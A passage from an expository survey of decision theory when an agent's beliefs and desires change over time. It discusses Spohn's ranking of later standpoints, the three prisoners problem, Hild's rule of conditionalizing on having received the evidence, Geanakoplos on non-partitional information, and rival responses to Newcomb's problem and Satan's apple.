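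The calculations quickly become unmanageable. By Spohn's count, a plan with four successive choices and two possible situations after each can involve 56 nested decision situations. He doubts that anyone has ever thought about her life this way, and relies on the simple cases to show that the theory is reasonable.

### Whether a ranking is needed

In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* (2009), Spohn argues that the usual models leave out something an agent needs to know. These models represent each later self by its beliefs, desires and options. He gives pairs of stories that fit the same model but seem to require opposite decisions.

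In one example, a patient is 50 per cent confident that he has a disease. Treatment is worth 2 to him if he has it and −2 if he doesn't, because of the side effects. Going without treatment is worth −10 if he has the disease and 2 if he doesn't. If he chooses now, treatment is worth 0 and no treatment is worth −4. He can take a free test, which has a 25 per cent chance of making him certain that he has the disease, a 25 per cent chance of making him certain that he doesn't, and a 50 per cent chance of giving him no information. The test is therefore worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and he should take it.

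In the companion story, a traveller thinks his train tomorrow morning is equally likely to leave at 8 or at 11. Arriving in time for the right train is worth 2, waiting three hours is worth −2, and missing it is worth −10. He can write both times down tonight. If he doesn't, there is a 50 per cent chance that he will remember both, a 25 per cent chance that he will remember only 8, and a 25 per cent chance that he will remember only 11. If he remembers only one time, he will be certain of it. Obviously he should write the times down, which is worth 0. But judged by the beliefs he will have in the morning, not writing them down is worth 1, just like the test. Judged by his present beliefs, going to the station late because he has forgotten the early train is worth −4, so not writing the times down is really worth 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0 = −1.

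These two stories don't quite prove Spohn's point. His model also includes the agent's present credence in each combination of facts and later beliefs, and it assigns 0 to the combinations in which the agent becomes certain of something false. That is right for a reliable medical test. But a traveller's memory doesn't usually drop only the wrong departure time, and if he knew that his did, he would do well to forget. Ordinarily, he should think that if he becomes certain of 11, there is still an even chance that the train leaves at 8. With these credences, the two stories differ in the model, and he can calculate the −1 without ranking anything. If an agent's beliefs change but her desires don't, her present credences about how well her later beliefs will fit the facts may make Spohn's ranking unnecessary.

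The other pair of stories is about desires, and its argument is much stronger. Late in the evening, someone is looking at a travel agency's beautiful brochure and wants to book a trip for €3,000. He can decide now to book it first thing in the morning, or he can sleep on it, in which case there is an even chance that he will no longer want to go. Spohn thinks it reasonable for him to mistrust the brochure and sleep on it. In the companion story, he is about to walk down a street full of hawkers and doesn't want to buy anything. He can ignore them, or he can listen, in which case there is an even chance that they will talk him into wanting their goods. Here it seems reasonable for him to ignore them.

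In both stories, the course he now prefers has a utility of 1 and the alternative 0, and these values may swap. There is no hidden fact for his later desires to track, so more detailed credences won't distinguish the stories. Spohn's ranking does distinguish them, and the calculations below apply Spohn's 1999 rule to these numbers.

| How he ranks the situation after the possible change | Value of committing himself now | Value of staying open | What he should do |
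|---|---|---|---|
| Superior, as with a night's sleep | 0.5 | 1 | Stay open |
| Inferior, as with the hawkers | 1 | 0.5 | Commit himself |
| Incomparable | 1 | 1 | Either |

If he trusts himself more after a night's sleep, he should evaluate committing to the trip now from the standpoint he would have had in the morning. That standpoint is an even mixture of wanting to go and not wanting to, so the trip is worth 0.5. Sleeping on it is worth 1, because he will get what he then wants. If he trusts himself less after listening to the hawkers, he keeps his present values. Listening is worth only 0.5, because half the time he will buy something he now thinks worthless.

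Spohn doesn't claim these attitudes are compulsory. Someone who has learned to value his rare moments of enthusiasm might think his evening self is the better judge of holidays.

### Changes for the better and for the worse

When only beliefs change, Spohn thinks a change is favourable if it is a way of getting information about the world. The mathematical form of the change doesn't determine whether it is favourable, because someone may lose a belief at random and still satisfy all the usual rules for updating. The reflection principle is therefore only a necessary condition for a favourable change. People who expect to learn something have reason to learn it as precisely as they can, which is why they wear glasses and teach their children to write legibly.

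Forgetting is the most common change for the worse. Others are drunkenness, wishful thinking, mistaking a dream for reality, and persuasion of any degree, including brainwashing. Spohn is undecided about some methods. Psychoanalysis may recover lost memories, while hypnosis can recover them or plant false ones. He would not trust an experience of religious illumination, but he knows that others hope for one.

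Spohn can't think of a purely conceptual change that would be for the worse. Someone who learns to make a new distinction can still do everything she could do before. But it is hard to plan for such a change, because she could foresee exactly which concept she will acquire only if she already had it.

Changes of desire are harder to sort. Many seem basic only because the model leaves out the change of belief that caused them. Spohn offers rough generalisations about the rest. Most people who take a sober view regard the changes that come with age as neither better nor worse, though some fight them. Becoming more cultivated is usually favourable and becoming cruder unfavourable, but people can also get sick of sophistication. He attaches particular importance to autonomy. People tend to distrust a new desire if someone else forced it on them and to accept it if they brought it about themselves,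 which may be why advertisers try to hide their influence.

| Change | Usual ranking of the later situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, education, finer concepts | Superior | Seek it, unless it costs too much |
| Forgetting, intoxication, brainwashing | Inferior | Avoid it, unless avoiding it costs too much |
| Ageing, many changes of taste | Incomparable | Judge each situation by its own values and, if she has a choice, go where expected utility is higher |

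Addiction doesn't fit neatly into any of these rows. Economists who model sophisticated addicts usually assume that being more addicted is worse. The only exception Spohn knows of is a 1979 paper by Roger McCain, which allowed for good addictions, such as one to classical music. Spohn thinks that most cases are mixed. A workaholic may have found one of the few lasting satisfactions in life, but may begin to suffer if work crowds out everything else. Because each agent has her own ranking, one model can cover both workaholics who welcome their condition and those who want to be rid of it.

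### The happy fool

Spohn refuses to add some utility to superior situations and subtract some from inferior ones. Doing so would be simpler, but it would let an agent trade wisdom for happiness. He asks why, given the choice, he shouldn't become a lucky idiot instead of an intellectual who is always in doubt.

Suppose a doubting intellectual values her life at 50. A drug would turn her into a contented fool who would value her life at 90, but the intellectual now values that life at 20. On Spohn's rule, the fool's valuation doesn't count, however high it is, so the intellectual compares 50 with 20 and refuses the drug. Giving her present situation a bonus for its better standpoint wouldn't always lead her to refuse. With a bonus of 30, she would compare 80 with 90 and take the drug. A bonus of 50 would stop her, but not if the drug were strong enough to make the fool value her life at 120.

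Spohn also objects that the agent would have to multiply the bonus by the probability of being in the superior situation. If the dinner guest is certain to get drunk however he travels, a bonus for being sober at midnight would not affect his choice of transport. But he still needs his sober standpoint to see that he should take a cab.

The rule sometimes allows people to make themselves less wise. The guest drinks the wine, although it will impair his judgement, because he has made sure, by taking a cab, that this won't matter much. If the intellectual found her doubts so painful that she valued the fool's life at 60 even before taking the drug, she should take it. But according to Spohn, the fool's own evaluation can't justify becoming a fool.

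What she should do then depends on whether she ranks the fool's situation as inferior or only as different. If she ranks it as only different, it is its own positive counterpart, so she should compare 50 with 90 and take the drug. Spohn's ranking has no degrees, and a small change of mind about it can have large consequences. This is uncomfortable, because the line between a change of taste and a decline in taste is often blurred. Someone who gives up novels for television may not know whether her taste has declined or only changed.

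The comparison of 50 with 90 also assumes that both selves measure utility on the same scale. Reevaluation requires this assumption whenever desires change, but the consistency constraint doesn't, since there the agent only has to know what each later self will prefer. Spohn acknowledges the assumption and says it doesn't worry him, but he doesn't defend it.

### Who does the ranking

The ranking is part of the agent's present situation, so it can change along with her beliefs and desires. At midnight, the dinner guest may feel that he is seeing things clearly and that his sober self is a coward. Suppose he decides to spend all his savings on a sailing boat, foresees that he will lose his nerve in the morning, and pays a non-refundable deposit. He is following Spohn's rule, because he expects to enter a situation he ranks as inferior and is protecting himself against what he would do there.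 The sober guest would rank the two situations the other way round, and he would be following the same rule.

Spohn hopes his framework will help moral philosophers work out the consequences of better and worse desires, but he takes the agent's ranking as given, just as decision theorists usually take her utilities as given. The comparison holds only in part, because the agent wanted the ranking to find out which of two sets of desires she should trust, and here each set comes with a ranking that favours it.

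An agent can often test beliefs by something other than autonomy. The guest, for example, can look up how many drunk drivers have accidents. For desires, autonomy is the best test Spohn offers, but it doesn't always work. Many smokers started of their own accord and still regard their craving as a change for the worse.

Strotz's impatient agent is a harder case, because neither of her selves is drunk or under anyone's influence. On Monday she thinks she will be too impatient on Tuesday, but on both days she gives half weight to anything that comes later. If she ranks Tuesday's standpoint as inferior because it favours the present, Monday's has the same fault, although on Monday both benefits are still in the future. Consistent planning gives priority to Monday's standpoint without any justification for doing so.

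Spohn raises a problem about the drunk who has not forgotten everything. The drunk is inclined to do one thing but dimly remembers that, when sober, he meant to do another, for reasons he can't recall. He might well suspect that his earlier judgement was better. The theory can't use this suspicion, because it gives the agent beliefs about her possible future situations but none about her past ones. In 1999, Spohn did not know how to handle such cases and thought they might require changes elsewhere in the theory. The backward-looking principle he added in 2023 helps with the drunk's credences, at least if he can remember what they were.

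### MacIntosh on future values

In *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, MacIntosh (2001) defends the view that an agent's reasons for acting are her present desires, and he does not use a ranking of standpoints to do so. Thomas Nagel had objected that this view makes imprudence rational, since someone could have good reason to do today what she will have good reason to undo tomorrow. MacIntosh replies that a rational agent's present and future values can conflict only in limited ways, because her present values restrict those she may acquire.

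On Spohn's account, an agent may replace a value only if doing so doesn't make what she valued less likely to come about. Someone who loves collecting peaches may come to prefer the fruit market to the rock market, because she can get peaches there. If peaches become extinct, she may take up philosophy instead, since her old desire can no longer achieve anything. A value can even give her a reason to get rid of it. A prisoner who wants a short sentence might find that others will help her only if she comes to care more about keeping agreements than about her sentence. She should then acquire the new value, and once she has it, she no longer has to act on the old one.

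An agent whose desires changed only in this way could plan without ranking her future selves, because her present values would already have approved the new ones. But hardly anyone is like this. MacIntosh accepts that growing older may replace a value with an opposing one whether the agent likes it or not. He thinks she should then treat the coming desire as a force of nature that she has to work with or around. In his example, someone would most like a demanding career, then a moderately demanding one, and least of all a series of temporary jobs. She foresees that she will strongly want children, which would probably ruin the demanding career and leave her with temporary work, so she should train for the moderately demanding one. Her future desire affects what she can achieve, but it gives her no reason to want now what she will want then.

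This is close to Spohn's treatment of changes for the worse. In both accounts, Ulysses should predict what he will do when he hears the song and evaluate it by the desires he has beforehand. The accounts differ when the agent doesn't regard the change as a decline. Suppose a woman of thirty can spend her savings on an expedition or keep them for a house when she is sixty. At thirty, she values the expedition at 10 and the house at 2. She knows that at sixty she will value the expedition at 0, even as a memory, and the house at 6, and she regards this as an ordinary effect of ageing. On MacIntosh's view, she should compare 10 with 2 and go. On Spohn's view, the later situation is incomparable and is therefore its own positive counterpart. If his formula is taken literally, she should compare 0 with 6 and stay at home, because the formula doesn't use her utilities at thirty.

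Neither answer is attractive, since most people in her position would give some weight to both evaluations. MacIntosh can allow for this if she now wants her later life to go well, but on MacIntosh's account someone without that desire has no reason to save. Spohn's account can give weight to what she enjoyed when she was young only if she still values it later.

Spohn and MacIntosh also disagree about education. Suppose a man who is bored by classical music could take a free course that would teach him to love it. Spohn thinks he should take the course if he ranks the educated standpoint as superior. MacIntosh thinks he has a reason to take it only if it would serve something he already wants, such as being a more cultivated person. One could try to reconcile the two views by treating Spohn's ranking as a present desire about which desires to have, and Spohn himself suggests that it captures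 such second-order preferences. But MacIntosh thinks that preferences can guide risky choices only if the agent would trade any one outcome against others at some odds. This requirement would again allow the bargain with the happy fool that Spohn wanted to prevent.

MacIntosh isn't certain either that an agent should always act on her present desires. If her values have changed in a way that her old values gave her no reason to accept, he leaves open whether she should act on the new ones or keep acting on the last values she acquired rationally.

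## When beliefs are formed in step with the circumstances

The dinner guest and the forgetful traveller go wrong because something has impaired them. But a later situation can also be inferior when the agent is sober, remembers everything and has learned nothing false. This happens when the way she acquires a belief or desire is correlated with the facts her decision depends on, and she doesn't allow for the correlation.

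### The three prisoners

A lottery has picked one of three prisoners, A, B and C, to be spared. The other two will die, and only the warder knows the result. A's credence that he will be spared is 1/3. He asks the warder to name one prisoner, other than A, who will die, and the warder, who never lies, says "B".

A reasons that the lottery must have picked either him or C, and that each was equally likely. He conditionalizes on the fact that B will die, so his new credence that he will be spared is (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2. If the warder had said "C", A would have reached 1/2 in the same way, so he can tell before he asks that either answer will make him more hopeful. He violates the reflection principle, because his present credence is 1/3 and the average of the credences he might have later is 1/2.

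Suppose someone will then offer him a bet that costs 0.45 and pays 1 if he is spared. After hearing the warder, he will value the bet at 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 and accept it. His present credence of 1/3 gives it an expected value of 1/3 − 0.45, a loss of about 0.12. Since he will take the bet whichever name he hears, he now has reason to stop himself from betting, for instance by not asking the warder or by paying up to 0.12 to have the offer withdrawn.

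To see where he goes wrong, suppose the warder tosses a coin to choose a name if A is the one to be spared. The possibilities then have these probabilities:

| Who will be spared | Warder says "B" | Warder says "C" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| B | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 0 |

When the warder says "B", only the first column is left. A's credence that he will be spared should be (1/6) ÷ (1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, so he has learned nothing about his own fate. But A conditionalized on "B will die". This is also true in the top right cell, where A is spared and the warder says "C", so A kept a possibility that the warder's answer had excluded.

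"B will die" and "C will die" each have a probability of 2/3, and these add up to 4/3 because both are true if A is spared. Good's theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent who treats these two facts as the possible results of asking.

Even a more sophisticated account of A's evidence cannot justify the move to 1/2 under both answers. *Superconditioning* (2024) proves that conditionalization can represent a shift from one set of credences to several possible later ones if and only if a general form of the reflection principle connects them.

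### Hild's independence condition

The philosopher Matthias Hild gave a general diagnosis of such cases. Hild (1998), in *The Coherence Argument Against Conditionalization*, re-examined the Dutch book arguments for rules of learning and replaced their usual standard of coherence with one taken from decision theory. As Spohn reports, Hild found that conditionalization relies on hidden assumptions, of which the most important is evidential independence. For any proposition h and any fact E that the agent might learn,

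P(h given E, and given that she comes to believe E) = P(h given E)

In other words, once she supposes that E is true, her coming to believe E must carry no further information about h.

This fails for A. Given that B will die, A's credence that he himself will be spared is 1/2. Given also that the warder tells him B will die, it is 1/3, because the warder had to name B if C was to be spared but had only an even chance of naming B if A was. If B will die and the warder doesn't say so, A is certain to be spared.

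A could have learned the same fact in a way that justified his reasoning. Suppose he had decided to steal a look at B's file. He would then have learned that B will die whenever that was true, so his learning it would have given him no information beyond the fact itself, and a credence of 1/2 would have been correct. He would also have had a 1/3 chance of reading that B was the one to be spared, which would have reduced his credence to 0. The average of his possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, as the reflection principle requires.

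Spohn mentions Freund's puzzle as another of Hild's examples. In one version, a friend holds two cards from a pack of two aces and two twos, and truthfully says that she has at least one ace. Five of the six possible hands contain an ace and only one contains both aces, so the credence that she has both should be 1/5. She then names an ace she holds, the ace of spades. Three hands contain that card, so naive conditionalization raises the credence to 1/3, as it would have if she had named the other ace.

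### Asking how the evidence arrived

*The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* (Spohn 2017) sets out Hild's remedy, which is that an agent should conditionalize on having received the evidence E, and not just on E. To do this she needs a view about the protocol, which determines what evidence she would receive in each way the world might be. People usually assume they will see whatever happens in front of them, but most have learned to allow for biased evidence in some cases.

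Hild proved that if evidence causes all the belief changes an agent expects, and she responds to it by a fixed rule, then she satisfies the reflection principle if and only if her rule is to conditionalize on having received the evidence. Spohn concludes that this is the basic rule of learning. Ordinary conditionalization agrees with it only under special conditions, and when the two rules conflict, the basic rule takes precedence.

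If A follows Hild's rule, his credence stays at 1/3 and he declines the bet. His later situation is not inferior, so he has no reason to avoid the warder. He can also profit from knowing the warder's habits. Suppose the warder says "B" whenever he truthfully can. Then "B" should raise A's credence to 1/2, and "C" should reduce it to 0. If he accepts the bet only after hearing "B", his expected gain is 2/3 × 0.05, or about 0.03. If he ignored the warder's habits, he would also accept after hearing "C", and his expected loss would still be 0.12.

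Often an agent doesn't know the protocol. If A has no idea how the warder chooses between two truthful answers, he should presumably think each equally likely, which gives the same result as the coin toss. Loschi, Iglesias and Wechsler (2006), in *Unpredictability, Probability Updating and the Three Prisoners Paradox*, consider a version in which A can't predict that he will receive any information. He therefore has no plan for interpreting it and must ask afterwards how likely he was to hear this news in each case. If he overhears a remark about B in the corridor, for example, the answer depends on why the guards were talking about B.

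In the positive counterpart of A's later situation, A has heard the same words and taken into account how they reached him. But like the forgetful traveller, he can calculate his loss without ranking any standpoints.

### Evidence that does not partition the possibilities

The economist John Geanakoplos studied a wider class of such errors in a 1989 paper. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, Geanakoplos (2021) describes an agent's information by listing, for each possible state of the world, the states she would then consider possible. These sets form a partition if every two of them are either identical or share no states.

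One of the examples has three states, a, b and c, with probabilities of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. In state a, the agent considers a and b possible. In b, she knows that the state is b. In c, she considers b and c possible. She can accept a bet that wins 1 in b and loses 1 in a or c. In a and c, she gives b a probability of 3/5, so the bet seems worth 1/5 to her. In b, she is certain to win. She therefore always accepts, and her expected result is 3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7. If she had learned nothing, she would have declined and got 0.

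Her mistake is like A's. In state a she still considers b possible, although she would know if she were in b. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos describe this as taking information at face value, without considering how it would differ in other states. According to Geanakoplos, an agent who became aware of the error could correct it by considering possible only those states in which she would have exactly the information she has now. In the example, she would then know which state she was in. A would consider only the cases in which the warder says "B", and would have a credence of 1/3.

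Giving overlapping pieces of evidence different weights doesn't always solve the problem. Spohn discusses a rule, proposed by Wagner in 1992, that sets the agent's new credence in h to a weighted average of her old credences in h given each piece of evidence. For A, both conditional credences are 1/2, so the average is 1/2 whatever the weights. Spohn says that the rule follows from the reflection principle if each weight is the probability of having received that evidence. The derivation presumably needs Hild's independence condition too, since the rule and the principle give different answers for A.

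Some errors of this kind are harmless enough that an agent should still want the information. Geanakoplos proved that an agent never expects to do worse than she would with coarser information that did form a partition, provided three conditions hold:

- She never rules out the true state.
- If she considers a state possible, then in that state she would know everything she knows now.
- Any two of her sets of possibilities either have nothing in common or one contains the other.

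If any of these fails, some decision exists in which the extra information makes her worse off. Prisoner A satisfies only the first.

Geanakoplos's example of a scientist satisfies all three. A decaying ozone layer would emit gamma rays, which she would notice and investigate. If there are no gamma rays, she doesn't notice their absence and remains unsure, whereas a better reasoner would conclude that the layer isn't decaying. Suppose the two states are equally likely and a bet wins 1 if the layer is decaying and loses 2 if it isn't. She accepts if she detects the rays and declines otherwise, for an expected gain of 1/2. If she couldn't detect the rays, she would always decline and gain nothing, so the ability to detect them makes her better off even though she learns nothing from their absence.

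Someone who forgets only bad news satisfies the first two conditions but not the third. Suppose she will receive two reports, each equally likely to be good or bad, and will remember only the good ones. A bet wins 1.5 if both reports are good and loses 1 otherwise. If she remembers one good report, she will think the other is equally likely to be good or bad, so she will value the bet at 0.25 and accept. She also accepts if she remembers two good reports, and declines if she remembers none. Her expected result is (1.5 − 1 − 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = −0.125, so she would do better without the reports. Her memories are all accurate, but what she forgets depends on what the reports contained.

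### Desires that arise in the wrong circumstances

Spohn thinks desires can be correlated with circumstances in a similarly harmful way. His main example is a strong appetite that comes from frustration the person may be only half aware of. Eating relieves hunger but not the frustration, so he ranks a situation with this appetite below the same situation without it.

Suppose that on half the evenings when someone wants to eat, she is hungry, and eating is worth 4 to her. On the other half she is frustrated, and eating is worth −2, because it leaves her still frustrated and uncomfortably full. Not eating is worth 0. She gets 1 on average if she treats every appetite as hunger, and 2 if she eats only when she is hungry.

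So far, the woman's mistake resembles A's, since she overlooks where her appetite came from. But when A thinks about the warder's choice, his credence should fall to 1/3, which removes his error. The woman may know that she is frustrated and that eating won't help, and still want to eat just as much. If her desire doesn't depend on the mistaken belief, correcting the belief can't correct her situation.

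Spohn's other example is people who fall in love only with those who keep their distance, and lose interest in anyone who responds. Some of them don't want to get close to anyone, so this pattern may suit them. Others suffer badly from it, and being in love with someone unapproachable is an inferior situation for them. The correlation is the same for both groups, and whether it is harmful depends on what else they want.

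Spohn proposes that someone who sees that a desire is counterproductive in this way should change her evaluation of acting on it. The frustrated eater should give eating out of frustration a negative value, and a smoker who realises that he is becoming addicted should do the same for future cigarettes. One might object that this is too easy, since people can't choose their desires at will. Spohn replies by distinguishing, as Anna Kusser does, between what a person judges desirable, what moves her to act and what satisfies her. He thinks that a person who judges that her evaluation should be different has thereby changed it. Her motivation may not change too, and with addictions or compulsive eating it often doesn't.

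### The passage of time

Spohn's boldest claim is that in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and Newcomb problems, the passage of time alone has this effect on beliefs. For example, suppose an agent will face the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she thinks she is equally likely to be either sort of chooser by then. The predictor hasn't yet made his forecast, and he is right 99 times in 100 for either sort.

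| Credence that the million is in the box | On Monday | On Tuesday, as Spohn would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Supposing she takes one box | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Supposing she takes both | 0.01 | 0.5 |

On Monday, her later act and the prediction are correlated, since both depend on what she will be like. On Tuesday, she has to treat them as independent. (She may by then know more about herself, in which case all three of Tuesday's figures will be higher or lower, but they will still be equal.)

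The change follows from Spohn's account of deliberation, on which an agent has no credences about an act while she is deciding whether to do it. She regards the act as a possible cause of other events but not as the effect of anything, so it can't be a sign of something that also influenced the predictor. If her credence in the million depended on her act, she would have to think she could influence the prediction, which she knows is false. But on Monday she isn't yet deciding what to do on Tuesday. She can have credences about the situations she might be in by then, each of which would determine what she does.

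The same happens in every round of a repeated dilemma. Before the first round, a player may think that her choice in the tenth is correlated with her partner's. But once she reaches the tenth round, she must treat her partner's choice as a fact that hers doesn't affect. Spohn calls this a "perspectival trap" and later uses it to argue that players can rationally cooperate. He notes that belief formation causes this trap, whereas desire formation causes the eater's, but he thinks the cases are otherwise similar.

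The similarity is open to doubt. A's error shows up as a change in his credence about a simple fact, from 1/3 to 1/2, which violates the reflection principle. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's credence that the million is there can stay at 0.5, or move to values that average 0.5, so her beliefs about the boxes satisfy the principle. Only the connection between her act and those beliefs has changed, and many causal decision theorists would say that even this connection hasn't changed. On their view, she can keep 0.99 and 0.01 as credences but shouldn't use them to evaluate her acts.

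A could also correct his error by asking how the news had reached him, but the agent in front of the boxes already knows how the predictor works and has conditionalized on everything she has learned. According to causal decision theory, she has made no mistake in updating, so a better method of updating can't help her. An evidential decision theorist would say she has made one if she evaluates her acts as though the correlation had disappeared. On that view, her mistake is as bad as A's and just as easy to correct, since she only has to keep using the correlation she recognised on Monday.

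A standpoint can be inferior even if the agent has made no mistake. Spohn gives the example of losing track of time. Someone without a clock may be certain of the hour now and expect to be unsure of it later. She will be right to be unsure then, but she shouldn't become unsure now, and she would rather have her later self rely on a watch. Her later standpoint is worse because she will have lost information. The agent in front of the boxes has lost none, so her standpoint can't be worse for that reason.

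It is also not enough for the act and the prediction to be correlated from an earlier point of view. Suppose the predictor had already filled the boxes on Sunday. On Monday the agent would still see the correlation, but binding herself to taking one box would be pointless on causal grounds, because the prediction would already be fixed. Spohn's argument concerns later rounds, in which the predictor or the other player has yet to act, so the earlier agent also has a chance to influence what happens.

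Spohn can't treat the two standpoints as merely different, as he does with many changes of taste. In 2017 he argued that any real change of belief makes the agent's position either better or worse. If the loss of the correlation is a change of belief, he has to say whether it is for the better or for the worse. From the agent's standpoint on Monday it is for the worse, because the choice she makes on Tuesday will tend to coincide with an empty box, but from her standpoint on Tuesday it is correct, because the contents of the box no longer depend on anything she can do.

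The dispute is therefore about whether one standpoint can be worse than another just because people who choose from it tend to end up with less, even when the agent has neither lost information nor made a mistake. People who think it can't will judge the later choice on its own, while people who think it can must explain why an agent who is reasoning correctly by the standards of causal decision theory should defer to the earlier standpoint.

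## The view that each later choice stands on its own

Defenders of the third position think nothing is wrong with the standpoint of the agent in front of the two boxes, no matter how little money people make by choosing from it. They judge her choice by what she believes, wants and can do at the time, and they don't think what she wished the day before gives her a reason to choose differently.

### What she wants beforehand

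According to a causal theorist, an agent who will choose on Tuesday wishes on Monday that she were a one-boxer only because her character can still affect the prediction. Ideally, she would have a one-boxer's character until the predictor had finished and then take both boxes, for $1,001,000. An accurate predictor makes that very unlikely, so she settles for a one-boxer's character and accepts that she will leave $1,000 behind.

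On this account, her two selves only appear to disagree. Both prefer taking two boxes once the predictor has filled them, and by Tuesday she can no longer influence the forecast, so she has no reason to pay for it.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that many of the one-boxers among his students weren't evidential decision theorists. They argued that committing to one box would make the million likely, and many of them would have taken one box even if both had been transparent. Schwarz agrees that an agent who hears about the game on Monday, before the prediction, should commit herself if she can, but her reason to commit is a reason to act on Monday, not a reason to choose one box on Tuesday. He thinks that committing turns her later self into an automaton, which takes one box without weighing anything or making a decision. So a rational agent may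 end up one-boxing, although in Schwarz's view nobody can rationally decide to one-box.

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a forum post that draws on Derek Parfit's arguments against Gauthier, gives a cruder example in which a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed some minimum. It would be good to fall below the minimum, but the resulting reasoning would still be bad.

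Brian Hedden defends a general version of the position, called time-slice rationality, in *Reasons without Persons* (2015). He holds that what someone should rationally believe or do at a given time depends only on her state of mind at that time. He also holds that her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. If she remembers on Tuesday that she wanted on Monday to one-box, she should treat this like the news that a stranger wanted her to. The stranger's opinion would be evidence if he knew something she didn't, but her Monday self knew nothing relevant that she has since forgotten.

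This view is compatible with much of Spohn's ranking. The dinner guest may distrust his midnight opinions as he would any other drunk's, and order a cab to protect himself from them. But once drunk, he isn't bound by what he decided sober. Similarly, neither self of Strotz's impatient agent has authority over the other, so she can be rational both on Monday, when she pays to have the 10 units locked away, and on Tuesday, when she wishes she hadn't. The drawback of the view is that someone can make a series of faultless choices and end up with an outcome she would have rejected at every point.

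### Why the two-boxers aren't rich

One-boxers sometimes taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replies for the two-boxers that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million." The opaque box was already empty when they chose. The predictor had reserved the million for people he expected to choose irrationally, or, as Lewis puts it, he had pre-rewarded irrationality. (Lewis says "pre-rewarded" because the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward.)

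Lewis would have liked this to be common ground, so that evidential theorists would also have to admit that a good enough predictor could make fools rich. He tried to construct a case for them and found that it was impossible. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave a million if and only if he expects the agent to make the choice that evidential decision theory condemns, whichever that is. One-boxing has the higher evidential value if and only if it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, because the $1,000 it costs is a thousandth of a million. There are three possibilities:

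- If the theory condemns one-boxing, the agent should expect a million if she takes one box and only $1,000 if she takes both. The theory then favours one-boxing.
- If it condemns two-boxing, she should expect $1,001,000 if she takes both boxes and nothing if she takes one. The theory then favours two-boxing.
- If it condemns neither, the predictor never leaves a million, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. The theory then condemns one-boxing after all.

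Each possibility contradicts itself. An evidential agent can't expect, as she chooses, that only the foolish choice will be richly rewarded in advance, because she should then make that choice. Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff. Bales similarly argues in *Richness and rationality* (2018) that the taunt doesn't settle whether causal decision theory is adequate.

Causal theorists have tried to break the standoff. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, describes a game with the same two boxes in which an observer fills the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes and takes only the opaque box every month. Green has green eyes and takes both. Blue gets richer, but only because the observer keeps giving him a chance at $1 million, and Blue gives up $1,000 every time he plays. Wells thinks the predictor in Newcomb's problem is just as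 partial. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, for example, he rewards whatever neural property the scan detects.

But the two games differ in important ways. An agent who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about it from her choice, so evidential theorists would also take both boxes in Blue and Green's game. And nobody can get blue eyes by reasoning differently, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards people because of how they will choose. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) argues that anyone who accepts the usual claim about Frankfurt cases cannot reply that poor two-boxers never had the opportunity to get more. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts on his own decision, but a hidden device would have made him do the same thing if he had been about to decide otherwise. The usual claim is that the device deprives him of the opportunity to do anything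 else.

Gallow proposes in *Riches and Rationality* that the mark of a rational agent is how much wealth she creates in the long run, not how much she has. Two-boxers presumably do better by that measure, because each adds $1,000 to whatever the predictor left. One-boxers are unlikely to accept the measure, though, because it already presupposes that the agent's choice gets no credit for the million.

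### What each agent would pay to avoid her later choice

Before the prediction, a two-boxer can expect $11,000 and a one-boxer $990,000, so a causal agent who hears about the game in time should pay up to $979,000 to bind herself to taking one box. An evidential agent needn't pay anything, because she will take one box anyway.

The evidential agent has a similar problem if she may look inside the opaque box before she chooses. If she sees that it is empty, one-boxing is worth $0 to her and two-boxing $1,000. If she sees the million, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. She will take both boxes whatever she sees, and if the predictor foresees this, she will probably see an empty box. If she doesn't look, she will take one box, and the predictor will probably have foreseen that and put the million in it.

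| Agent | When she pays | What she pays to avoid | Expects if she doesn't pay | Expects before deducting the payment | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Before the prediction | Choosing freely | $11,000 | $990,000 | $979,000 |
| Evidential | After the prediction | Choosing after looking | $11,000 | $990,000 | $979,000 |

Wells gets a figure of $799,000 for the evidential agent because his predictor is right only 90 per cent of the time.

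Both agents prefer their present situation to a later one in which they will be sober, rational and at least as well informed. The causal agent's payment changes what the predictor will find when he examines her, so it can cause the million to be in the box. When the evidential agent pays, the contents of the box are already fixed, and a causal theorist will say she is giving up a large sum to avoid bad news. An evidential theorist can answer that this is no stranger than one-boxing, and that the later self who looks and takes both boxes makes no mistake, given what she has seen. Theorists of both schools can therefore hold the third position.

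### Satan's apple

In Newcomb's problem, one can always blame a bad outcome on the predictor, but the disaster that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne described doesn't involve a predictor. As Meacham retells it, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the size of the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all after two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10, but she can safely accept any finite number.

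Eve is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. If she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway, and if she takes only finitely many, one more won't get her expelled. So she takes every piece, gaining 1 from the apple and losing 10 from expulsion, for a total of −9. If she had stopped after ten pieces, she would have had about 0.999. Her beliefs and desires don't change, and no single choice is a mistake.

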